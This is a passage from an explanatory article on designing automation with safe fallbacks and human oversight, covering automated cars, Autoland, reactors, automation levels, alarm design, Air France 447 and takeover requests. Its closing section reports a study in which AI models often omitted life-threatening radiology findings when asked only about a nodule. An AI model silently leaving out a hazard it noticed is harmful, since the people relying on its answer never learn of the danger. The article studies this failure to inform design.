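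Smith accepts that stopping is better than driving on blindly, and that a car that cannot detect traffic in the next lane should not move into it, but would still have the damaged car reduce the risk as far as it can. The dispute is therefore mostly about what the manufacturer should have built beforehand, such as spare sensors or a backup power supply, and what it may claim for the result. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith later applied the same test to robotaxis that stopped in traffic during a power cut in San Francisco.

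The reply is also weaker the longer the car has to wait for help. The total risk of a stopping place is roughly

risk of getting there + (risk per minute once stopped × minutes until someone moves the car).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that stopping in the lane carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of a serious crash, and each minute spent there adds 1 in 10,000. Creeping to the shoulder with damaged sensors carries a risk of 1 in 1,000, but each minute there adds only 1 in 100,000. Stopping in the lane is safer if help arrives in under 11 minutes. If help takes an hour, the lane is nearly four times as dangerous as the shoulder. The real figures would depend on the road and the damage, but a designer can't tell which place is safer without knowing how long recovery takes.

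Smith concedes that this minimum standard is hard to apply in practice because the line between the automation and the rest of the car is unclear. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. It still seems the right standard to design to, provided that nobody treats it as an instruction to reach the shoulder regardless of the risk.

### The new UN rule leaves the stopping place open

In June 2026, a UN forum approved rules for fully automated driving that go well beyond lane keeping (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They require the automation to drive at least as well as a competent human. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but under a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object. The rule takes effect at the end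 of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. This fits the January 2027 date a UN official gave in a report carried by CTV News.

Regulation 157 will probably continue alongside Regulation 185, since the Council of the EU listed it among the existing rules up for amendment at the same June meeting. The two regulations work quite differently. Regulation 185 relies less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its written case that the system is safe, and monitoring after the cars are on the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

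The new framework separates systems that need a *fallback user*, a person who must take control on request, from those that do not. If that person fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, along with a European road safety group, apparently want the text to be more explicit. In autumn 2026 they asked for wording that requires this fallback when the time for a takeover runs out or was never long enough, according to papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

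There is also no minimum standard of the kind Smith wants. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as possible outcomes, without ranking them. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a paper on incident reporting, points out that a manufacturer need not report a vehicle that reaches its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place, and that the regulation does not define an unsafe place. In July the working group postponed the question of stopping places that contribute to a later collision. Until it returns to the subject, an incident like Wuhan could formally count as a success if the cars stopped as their makers had planned.

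### Landing without a pilot

An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its default has to include a landing. Garmin's Emergency Autoland, available on some light aircraft since 2020, can land the plane when nobody aboard is able to fly it. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it starts by itself when it detects that the pilot is not responding. It chooses an airport by comparing factors such as distance, runway length, weather, terrain and fuel. Then it flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. It keeps air traffic control informed by synthetic voice and passengers informed through messages on the screens.

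The first reported use of Autoland in a real emergency was in December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and Autoland landed it safely at an airport near Denver. The system's synthetic voice announced that the pilot was incapacitated. The company that operated the aircraft later said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and could still fly. By its account, the system switched itself on when the cabin pressure fell, and the pilots left it on because they faced cloud, ice and mountains with a fault they did not understand.

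This is good evidence that Autoland can complete a real flight in difficult conditions. But it is only one landing, and two capable pilots were there to intervene, so it is weaker evidence for the case the system was built for, in which nobody on board can fly the aircraft.

Autoland works only if the aircraft can still fly normally, with engine power and satellite navigation, and can reach a runway with a suitable approach in its database. It could not land an aircraft with jammed controls. It also cannot process controllers' replies, so they have to move other traffic out of its way. Its safe state is still much better than a stopped robotaxi's, because an aircraft standing on a runway can stay there until help comes.

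### Reactors that need no operator action

A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, about 6 or 7 per cent of full power at first and around half a per cent a day later. Most existing plants remove this heat with pumps or valves that need power, and may eventually need people as well. Some newer designs are meant to need neither. They combine a core that produces little power for its size with fuel that tolerates high temperatures, so the heat can escape through the reactor vessel into the surrounding air or ground. The nuclear reaction also slows by itself as the core gets hotter.

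Engineers tested part of this idea in April 1986 at Experimental Breeder Reactor II in Idaho. They disabled the automatic shutdown and switched off the main coolant pumps at full power. The temperature rose, the core materials expanded, and the reaction died away without damage to the reactor. In a second test, they cut off the reactor's normal means of removing heat, with a similar result. These were planned tests of two kinds of failure on one small reactor, so each new design still needs its own evidence.

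Part 53, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing framework for new kinds of reactor, allows for plants that do not rely on people to limit an accident. Under the text that the commission proposed in 2024, the designer of such a plant has to show that radiation doses would stay within the limits without human action, and that the backup layers of protection do not depend on people either. Operators could then work under a simpler form of licence than at plants that do rely on people, but someone would still have to monitor the reactor and be able to shut it down.

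The designers of a passively cooled plant have to show that it stays safe if the crew never acts, whereas those of a conventional plant have to show that the crew can act in time. The case for passive cooling assumes that the designers have thought of the accidents that matter and that the path for the heat stays intact. An earthquake beyond the design limits, sabotage or a botched repair could block that path. Passive cooling doesn't diagnose the fault or restart the plant, but it can give people days to work on both.

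## Dividing the work between people and automation

A reactor that cools itself can do without people for days, but engineers can build few systems that way. In most systems, people and machines share the work, and the designer has to decide which parts to automate and how much the machine may do without human approval. More automation usually improves performance in routine operation, but researchers disagree about how much it worsens the outcome when the automation fails.

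### Four stages and ten levels

Suppose two airliners will pass dangerously close in eight minutes unless an air traffic controller intervenes. The job has four stages: gathering information (where each aircraft is and how fast it is moving), analysing it (their paths will cross), deciding what to do (turn one of them), and acting (sending the pilot the instruction). In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers choose the amount of automation separately for each stage. Software could, for example, do all the gathering and analysing but leave the decision entirely to the controller.

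The amount of automation can also vary within a stage. The table places the two airliners on a ten-level scale for decisions, as given in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998).

| Level | What the computer does about the conflict |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the controller works out a solution unaided |
| 2 | Lists every turn, climb or speed change that would work |
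| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one, such as turning the northbound aircraft right |
| 5 | Sends that instruction if the controller approves |
| 6 | Sends it after 30 seconds unless the controller vetoes it |
| 7 | Sends it, then tells the controller |
| 8 | Sends it, and tells the controller only if asked |
| 9 | Sends it, and tells the controller only if the program's rules call for it |
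| 10 | Sends it and takes no account of the controller |

At level 5 the controller is in the loop, meaning the automation acts only if the controller approves, and at level 6 the controller is on the loop, meaning it acts unless the controller vetoes the action in time. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the controller is told after the automation has acted, so the steps between levels are not equal. The council's panel did not intend the levels as a measurement.

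The *degree of automation* is how much of a task the machine does, counting both which stages it handles and how much it does at each. A system that finds a conflict and suggests a turn has a higher degree than one that only finds the conflict. Some systems cannot be ranked this way. It is unclear whether a program that does all the analysis but suggests nothing is more automated than one that does a little analysis and suggests a lot.

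A panel recommended extensive automation for gathering, combining and presenting information, according to a summary from the National Academies. For decisions, it recommended a lower limit on automation when uncertainty and risk are higher. A computer can safely decide to pass an aircraft to the next air traffic controller because the result is easy to predict. The result of a computer's instruction to a pilot is harder to predict, since the pilot may misunderstand it or be unable to comply, so the panel wanted less automation for that task.

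Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a working group on cockpit automation which found that several airlines had written policies around fixed levels of automation and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management computer on and off independently, and the combinations do not fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. These are good reasons not to use a level number as a specification. The four stages are more useful because they at least make a designer consider what the person will still do at each one.

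### Recovering from a failure

In the best-known early experiment on dividing work between people and automation, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and the help of an expert system, a program that recommends decisions based on stored rules. They compared five arrangements: the person decided alone, the program gave advice, the program acted if the person approved, the program acted unless the person vetoed it, or the program did everything.

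When the expert system failed and people had to make the decisions themselves, those who had relied on more automation generally took longer to decide and had poorer situation awareness. Partial automation did less harm than full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had been watching the system produce answers instead of working them out themselves.

The National Research Council gives a similar explanation. People are less aware of changes made by somebody or something else than of changes they make themselves. Displaying what the automation is doing helps, but the panel concluded that people also need to make active choices if they are to remember the state of the system.

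Who carries out an action may matter as well as who chooses it. Endsley and Kaber found in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) that having the computer carry out the chosen actions helped people most in normal operation but made recovery worse after a failure. In *Task partitioning effects* (2014), twelve professional pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when the system was partly automated than when it was fully automated.

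Single experiments of this kind are small and sometimes contradict one another. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that several of them published in 2014. They call the pattern they found the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

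For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and compared this order with the results. A correlation of +1 would mean that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 that it always got worse. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation failed. Situation awareness also tended to fall with more automation (−0.29), though two experiments found that it rose. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a failure, and five of these found that it got worse with more automation.

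The trade-off looked sharpest where automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. Only two of the six measured recovery, so the recovery figure is much less reliable than it looks. The method also records only whether a difference was statistically significant, not how large it was, so a designer can learn that recovery tends to get worse but not whether it will take two seconds longer or two minutes.

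The meta-analysis still suggests that if people will have to recover from failures, it is better to automate the gathering and analysis of information first and leave them some of the choosing and acting. It does not support the popular rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because recovery seemed to get worse with each increase in automation, and there was no level below which automation had no such effect.

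### The dispute over real control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning object that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about professionals. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and in one of those, military personnel did a task outside their expertise. When they looked at those four separately, they found hardly any sign of the predicted pattern. A task that a student can learn in a few hours may be fundamentally different from running a power station.

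The two researchers had come to this view through simulator studies at the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, which they presented in a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then tested the lumberjack effect directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. They put licensed nuclear crews in a simulator of a complete control room, where the crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness improved, but their workload and how well they dealt with failures did not measurably change.

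Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections:

- The wrong thing failed. A valve in the plant would not close, but the procedure system went on working. More help from a working system might well make it easier to deal with a broken valve.
- The measure of situation awareness asked crews which readings mattered, rather than what the readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
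- The crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.
- It did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare ordinary operation with failure.

The first objection seems to rule out reading the experiment as a refutation of the lumberjack effect. The experiment tested how well people handle a plant fault with the help of automation, while the lumberjack effect is about how well they cope when the automation itself fails. The objection about the experiment's size is weaker than it sounds, because the meta-analysis also relies on small experiments. The reply doesn't fill the gap that Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out. Wickens and colleagues concede that whether the effect carries over to complex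 work remains an open question.

The nuclear result is still useful to a designer because plant faults are common and crews have to handle them with the automation running. A rail signalling experiment had similar results. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that signallers reported less workload with more automation, even when train services were disrupted, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. The researchers also thought a middle level could bring much of the benefit at a lower cost.

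In a fairer test of the disputed claim, licensed crews would use the procedure system long enough to trust it, and then it would skip a step or report an open valve as closed. The experimenters would compare how soon crews with different degrees of support noticed the error and how well they recovered. For now, designers have good evidence that automation helps professionals handle faults elsewhere in the plant, and some evidence, mostly from novices, that it hurts operators' performance when the automation itself fails. It would be rash to conclude from the nuclear study that designers can rely on the crew in both cases.

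### Rarer failures and worse rescues

The number of accidents depends on both how often the automation fails and how often the person then fails to rescue the situation:

accidents per hour = automation failures per hour × share of rescues that fail.

The following numbers are invented to show how the two interact.

| System | Automation fails | Rescues that fail | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Once in 1,000 hours | 10% | One in 10,000 hours |
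| Ten times more reliable, operators out of practice | Once in 10,000 hours | 80% | One in 12,500 hours |
| Ten times more reliable, operators as good as before | Once in 10,000 hours | 10% | One in 100,000 hours |

If failures become ten times rarer and operators stay as good at rescuing the system, the accident rate falls by 90 per cent. If operators also become eight times as likely to fail at a rescue, it falls by only 20 per cent.

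In this example the new system cannot do worse than the old one, because even if every rescue failed there would be one accident in 10,000 hours, as before. But a new system can do worse if operators were already very good at rescues. If only 2 per cent of rescues had failed with the original system, it would have had one accident in 50,000 hours. The new system, with 80 per cent of rescues failing, would then have four times as many accidents. So the better operators are at rescuing a system, the more a designer should find out before changing their job.

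People may get worse at stepping in when automation fails as failures become rarer. The National Research Council reports that people monitoring for rare events need stronger evidence before they respond, so they miss more of them or notice them later. In experiments with highly reliable automation, people were worse at detecting failures than when they did the task by hand, especially if they had other tasks to do.

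Companies may also use automation to run the system closer to its limits. If better software allows aircraft to fly closer together, a controller has less time to separate them when the software fails, and may also need longer to respond. Suppose the time available falls from 120 to 90 seconds while the time required rises from 60 to 80 seconds. Together, these changes cut the margin from 60 seconds to 10, though neither looks alarming by itself. A designer who counts the extra capacity as a benefit should therefore also compare the time available with the time required at the new spacing.

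The formula leaves out accidents that people cause during ordinary manual work. Where such accidents are common, automation can be much safer overall even if almost every rescue fails. The calculation also counts every failure without a successful rescue as an accident, but a good automatic fallback would prevent them.

### The case for leaving people out

Designers keep people involved to take over when automation fails, but also because they expect a person and a machine together to make better decisions than either alone. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. The losses were in decision tasks, while there were signs of gains in creating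 things such as text. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most of the AI in them was far weaker than today's, so the averages are now mainly of historical interest. But the losses where the AI is better have, if anything, become more important as AI has improved.

A reviewer improves on an AI only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent of its 50 errors corrects 20 cases. If they also wrongly overturn 3 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, they add about 28 errors, and the team does worse than the AI alone. To break even, the reviewer must wrongly overturn no more than about 2 per cent of the correct decisions. If the AI improves to 990 correct decisions and the reviewer still catches 40 per cent of its errors, that limit drops to 0.4 per cent. As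 the AI improves, a reviewer who used to make the results better can therefore start making them worse, even if they work exactly as before.

People may also overturn automated decisions for poor reasons. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) cites a laboratory experiment in which people working with automation far more capable than themselves felt they contributed too little and intervened more often than necessary.

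More recent evidence is less discouraging. In a 2025 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who worked with a diagnostic AI were more accurate than clinicians with ordinary reference tools. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the AI alone. The trial supports giving clinicians the AI, but it does not show that clinicians improved on the AI's diagnoses. It also does not show what would happen with a patient in the room, where a clinician may notice something that nobody has typed in.

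It may be better to leave a person out of individual decisions if the AI is more accurate than the person on realistic cases, including unusual ones, and the person sees nothing that the AI does not. The argument for having nobody responsible for the system is weaker. An AI that is more accurate on average can still occasionally make an error so large that any employee would have stopped it, or start to fail on a new kind of case. A person can watch for these problems by sampling decisions and monitoring the results, without reviewing every case.

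*When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a procedure, developed at the bank Santander's AI lab, for deciding which roles to automate. Once a role passes a test of financial benefit, the procedure scores four risks of automating it from 0 to 1: losing undocumented know-how, losing resilience, exposure to regulation, and damaging trust. In the paper's example, a British loan-approval role scores 0.85 for regulatory exposure, above the limit of 0.70, so the AI does the work and a person supervises it.

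In-house experts set the weights and limits by consensus, and only worked examples support the procedure. It also cannot establish that the supervisor in the loan example would catch a bad decision. A legal requirement may be a sound reason to employ that person, but the designer still has to find out what the person can do. The paper's more useful idea is to add up decisions across a whole process. If each of the five steps in approving a loan, taken on its own, looks safe to automate, a bank may automate all five and find that no one can do the job when the system fails. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues would issue a warning once automation accounts for 80 per cent of the working time, unless regulation requires a person at one of the steps.

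### Three ways to share the work

**The person decides first and the machine checks.** The operator still has to think through each case, and the experiments on recovery suggest this is worth preserving. However, this arrangement saves no labour, and the machine may flag too many decisions. The National Research Council gives the example of a warning system that catches 999 of every 1,000 hazards and raises a false alarm in 5.9 per cent of safe cases. If one case in 1,000 is hazardous, only about one alarm in 60 is real. A machine that checks for a competent person's rare mistakes has the same problem, and the person will soon learn to ignore it.

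Having a person decide first and a machine check the decision suits decisions that are few, important and leave time for a second look, provided that the person and the machine tend to make different mistakes. For example, a pharmacist's software can check a prescription against the patient's allergies. The arrangement is a poor choice when the machine is much more accurate, because the person may defend a worse answer. The order may matter less than expected, since the trial by Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between clinicians who gave their opinion before the AI and those who gave it after. The trial did not test whether clinicians could still diagnose well after a year of seeing the AI's opinion first.

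In one arrangement, suggested by Bainbridge, the person does the work for part of each shift and the automation does it for the rest. At the Yokkaichi plant, an operator could adjust the two valves by hand for half an hour a day, although this wastes some heat and makes the level less steady. Manual control keeps the operator familiar with how the process currently behaves and gives some practice, but keeping up skill over years takes more than this.

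The risk of the manual periods has to be small. Suppose manual control is ten times as risky per hour as automatic control. If people take over for 5 per cent of the time, the total risk rises by 45 per cent, before counting any errors at the handovers. To be worth it, the practice would have to prevent more accidents than it adds. Alternation therefore suits slow, forgiving processes in which a clumsy adjustment costs money but does not kill anyone.

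In *adaptive automation*, the machine takes over more of the work when the operator is busy and hands some back when the workload drops. The trigger might be the number of aircraft in a sector, the operator's performance, or physical signs of strain such as heart rate. In principle, this helps operators through busy periods and keeps them involved the rest of the time.

The choice of stage also matters for adaptive automation. In one air traffic control experiment, performance was better when the adaptive automation gathered information or carried out actions than when it analysed information. This partly conflicts with the general advice to automate analysis before action. But when people went back to manual control, they did better if the computer had been gathering or analysing information. A designer could reasonably start with adaptive automation of information gathering, which did well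 on both measures, and test any further automation with real operators.

Adaptive automation suits work whose load varies widely for visible, predictable reasons, such as the morning peak at an airport. The operator can tell in advance when the machine will take over a task and when it will hand the task back. Adaptive automation is much less suited to emergencies. A failed sensor may be causing the operator's extra work, and the machine would then take on more of the job just when its information is wrong. The machine also should not hand work back simply because the operator seems to have little to do, since a quiet operator may be asleep.

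## Keeping the operator informed of what the automation is doing

However a designer divides the work, an operator who may have to step in needs current information about both the automation and the process it controls. The operator should be able to see four things at any moment.

| What the operator needs to see | What a display at the Yokkaichi tower might show | A flight on which the pilots missed or lacked it |
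|---|---|---|
| What the automation is doing | The model is opening a valve to raise the level | Near Amsterdam, the autothrottle had stopped holding 144 knots |
| What it will do next | The model will close the other valve in ten minutes | MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it |
| How close it is to its limits | One valve is already 90 per cent open | The autopilot of the Boeing 747 had almost run out of correction |
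| Whether its inputs are sound | Two level sensors disagree | MCAS relied on a sensor that read about 20 degrees too high |

Status readings should come from the equipment itself, because a light that shows only the command to close a valve can mislead operators, as one did at Three Mile Island in 1979.

### How automation hides trouble

Many operators watch only the result, such as the level in a tank. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can hide a fault, because the controller corrects for the fault's effects until it no longer can.

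Suppose a valve that is 40 per cent open keeps a tank at its target level. A leak starts and grows, and the automation compensates by opening the valve another 5 percentage points every hour. The level stays on target for 12 hours, until the valve is fully open. Then the level starts to fall, and an operator who was watching only the level has had no earlier warning. An alarm set to sound when the valve passes 60 per cent would sound after 4 hours, leaving the operator 8 hours to find the leak before the level falls.

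A display should therefore show how hard the automation is working, and preferably how long it can continue:

time left = remaining margin ÷ rate at which the automation is using it up.

This estimate assumes that the problem grows at a steady rate. If the leak starts to worsen faster, the operator has less time than the display shows.

### Six hours on batteries

On 17 September 1991, AT&T switched its telephone building at 33 Thomas Street in Manhattan from street power to its own generators, at the request of the local utility. Horn (2026), in *How one Manhattan power room took down FAA air traffic control*, reconstructs what followed. At 10:10 a.m., a voltage spike tripped a badly adjusted relay and knocked out the rectifiers on the 20th floor, which supplied direct current to the transmission equipment. Batteries took over at once. The voltage dropped slightly and then held steady, and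 every line kept working. (Newspapers at the time reported that the generator had failed.)

The batteries gave the staff more than six hours to reset the relay, but nobody knew there was a problem. An indicator lamp had burned out. A second alarm circuit was missing a metal strap, and nobody had checked it for fifteen months. A bell rang, but someone had clamped it, making it too quiet to hear. An alarm inside the power room was visible, but no one walked through until the evening. The people who normally watched the alarms were away learning to use a new alarm system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Ordered to Doublecheck Faulty Systems* (1991).

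The batteries ran out at about 4:40 p.m. Controllers at New York's radar centre and three main airports lost their radar feeds, primary radios and computer links at the same time, because the main and backup lines all depended on the same power room. GAO's *Interruptions of Telephone Service* (1993), a fact sheet from the US Congress's audit office, reports 1,174 cancelled or delayed flights and 85,000 affected passengers. Restoring full service took more than seven hours.

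The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Tells FCC of Its Plan to Avoid Outages in Future* reports that AT&T blamed its employees. The Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator, found failures in the power equipment, the alarms and the management.

The second alarm circuit also had a basic design flaw. Its wire carried current only during a fault, so a broken circuit looked the same as a healthy power supply. If current had flowed all the time and its loss had triggered the alarm, the alarm would have gone off as soon as the strap went missing. Software can do the same with a *heartbeat*, a message a program sends every few seconds, so that a missing message counts as a fault.

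Bainbridge's rule was that automatic systems should fail obviously. A system can follow this rule and still have backup batteries, as long as it makes the fault obvious while it keeps working. Without such a warning, a system that carries on for six hours fails less obviously than one that loses power immediately. The building's batteries worked well, but it lacked a reliable signal that they were in use and would last until late afternoon.

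### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The airspeed shown on the left side was initially wrong for only 29 seconds, but the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

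The aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose. The sequence below comes from the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigators.

| Time after disconnection | What the pilots saw or heard | What the aircraft was doing |
|---|---|---|
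| 0 s | An alarm and a light for the autopilot | Starting to roll right |
| About 5 s | A brief stall warning, then falling speed readings | Pitching up, because the pilot flying had pulled back |
| Up to 46 s | A changing list of fault messages, and an altitude alert for 34 seconds | Climbing and losing speed |
| 46 s | A stall warning that lasted 54 seconds | Approaching a stall, then stalling |
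| About 1 min 40 s | The stall warning stopped | Falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| After about 2 min 10 s | The stall warning returned when the pilot lowered the nose | Still stalled |

Several of the aircraft's systems had detected the faulty airspeed measurements, but their messages listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. None identified the airspeed problem or pointed the pilots to the right procedure. One gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the main danger was flying too fast.

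The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, disappeared and then came back without any action by the crew. When it came back, it was set to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow the bars, which would have led him to keep the nose up during the stall warning.

The stall warning was also misleading once the stall was deep. It shut off when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Lowering the nose was the right response, but when the pilot did so, the speed readings became valid again and the warning came back. It stopped when he wrongly raised the nose.

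The aircraft's controls also hid part of the problem. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who tries to hold altitude as the speed drops has to pull back harder and harder, and can feel that something is wrong. The A330 did not require this, even after it had lost its automatic stall protection. The stabiliser moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute. The second pilot could not easily see what the first was doing with his sidestick.

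The BEA recommended reviewing when the guidance bars should reappear and how the stall warning works at very low speeds. It also asked regulators to study a dedicated warning for this kind of sensor fault, a visual stall warning, and a direct reading of the angle of attack. Pilots had no such reading, although it would have shown most clearly how close the aircraft was to its limit.

Displays were only part of the explanation. The investigators also criticised the pilots' training and could not establish why the pilot flying kept pulling back after his first startled reaction. But almost all crews who heard the stall warning in the earlier incidents they studied found it surprising and irrelevant, so the reaction can't be explained by two unusually poor pilots. In May 2026, a Paris appeal court reversed a lower court's decision and convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter,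 according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026).

### Mode confusion

*Mode confusion* occurs when an operator thinks the automation is in one mode while it is in another. An action or reading then means something different from what the operator expects. On one airliner, pilots entered either a rate or an angle of descent through the same small display, where 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees.

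In 1990, an Airbus A320 was approaching Bangalore when the pilot selected a lower target altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target, the selection also switched the automation to open descent mode. The engines went to idle, and the aircraft maintained its speed by descending steeply. The crew apparently did not expect the mode to change. They discovered it 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle, and the aircraft crashed short of the runway.

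A simulator experiment in the early 1990s suggested that such gaps were common. Twenty airline pilots had to abandon a takeoff, and 13 did not realise that the automatic throttle was still controlling the engines. Only four handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he was just following standard procedure. The researchers had designed the flight to expose misunderstandings, so these numbers are not error rates for ordinary flights.

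The simplest remedy is to build fewer modes. If the system needs several, the display should make them easy to tell apart and show what will trigger the next change. The system should also signal any change the operator did not ask for with a sound or vibration, because the operator may be looking elsewhere.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

An alarm should mean that the operator must act soon. The main standards for process plants, the international IEC 62682 and the American ISA-18.2, define it roughly this way. Information that needs no response belongs on a display or in a log.

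Both standards give target alarm rates for each operator. An average of about one alarm every ten minutes is likely to be acceptable, and an average of about two is the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as an *alarm flood*, and a plant should spend less than about 1 per cent of its time in one.

If each alarm takes two minutes to understand and deal with, one alarm every ten minutes takes up a fifth of the operator's time. Ten alarms in the same period would need 20 minutes of work. In 1994, two operators at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

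An alarm system can have a good average alarm rate and still flood the operator. A plant with 144 alarms a day averages one every ten minutes, even if 100 of them arrive together when a compressor stops. Designers should therefore also check the number of alarms in the worst ten minutes, and test how the system handles a major failure.

Most alarms in a flood usually have the same cause. When a pump stops, flow, pressure and temperature alarms may all follow. The system can group these under a single alarm for the pump. A warning about the speed probes would have helped in a similar way on flight 447. The operator must still be able to open the full list, because one of the grouped alarms may have a different cause.

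Warnings can also escalate as time runs out. With the batteries in New York, the first warning could have gone to the staff on duty at 10:10, a louder one to the control room when four hours of power remained, and a call to a senior manager when two hours remained. An alarm's priority should depend on how bad the outcome would be and how soon someone has to act. The standards suggest making only about 5 per cent of alarms high priority, since the label means little if half of them have it.

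False alarms take time to check and also make people less likely to respond to later alarms. In experiments by James Bliss and colleagues in 1995, most people responded to an alarm about as often as it had proved true, or about a quarter of the time if it had been right a quarter of the time. Turbulence at cruising altitude can briefly trigger an A330's stall warning after certain faults, and BEA thought this was likely to damage the warning's credibility.

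Making an alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms but leaves the operator less time to respond. In the leaking tank example, an alarm at 60 per cent left 8 hours, while one at 90 per cent would leave 2. Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait to see whether the condition persists before sounding the alarm. A one-minute delay matters little if the operator has hours, but in Uber's test car, a one-second delay used up most of the remaining time.

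### What a takeover request should contain

A takeover request tells a driver, who is often doing something else, to take control within a limited time. It should combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, because drivers respond more slowly to a visual signal alone. Vibration in the seat can alert a driver listening to loud music, and will work better than vibration in the steering wheel when the driver is not holding it.

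If the system can predict that it will need the driver to take over, it can give a calm notice first and the request later. The driver then has a chance to put down a phone and look at the road before taking over becomes urgent.

A takeover request should make clear what the person has to take over, why, and how long they have. Jeamin Koo and colleagues (2015) compared spoken messages about automatic braking in a driving simulator. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing, such as braking, drove poorly. Those who heard the reason, such as an obstacle ahead, drove better. Drivers who heard both drove most safely but found the messages more irritating. The messages did not ask drivers to take control, so the study is only indirect evidence about takeover requests.

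At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a ten-word message lasts 4 seconds, which is 40 per cent of a 10-second time budget. A designer could start with a tone and two or three words, such as "Brake, lane blocked", and put the rest on the screen. If the automation has been holding a large correction, the car or aircraft may lurch as soon as it disengages, so the person needs a warning before taking over, which the pilots of the Boeing 747 did not get.

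### Hazards that an AI model leaves out

An AI system can fail silently even when everything in its answer is correct. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether models omit dangerous findings when a user asks about something else. The study's name comes from inattentional blindness in people. In a well-known experiment, 83 per cent of radiologists searching a chest scan for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted.

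Shin wrote 64 radiology descriptions that each contained a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung with air building up under pressure. Shin gave each description to four models with three instructions: to report everything significant, to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, or to report only the nodule.

When asked for everything, the models mentioned the dangerous finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the dangerous finding in 8 per cent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 per cent. None of the models mentioned it when told to report only the nodule.

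A fair objection is that the models were only following instructions. That explains the omissions well under the strictest instruction, which told the models not to mention anything else. It explains them less well for the detailed work-up, which did not forbid other findings. Few clinicians who asked for one would want the model to leave out a collapsed lung. Shin replies that people in the gorilla experiments also miss things because of their instructions. Whatever the reason for the omission, the person reading the answer does not learn about the hazard.

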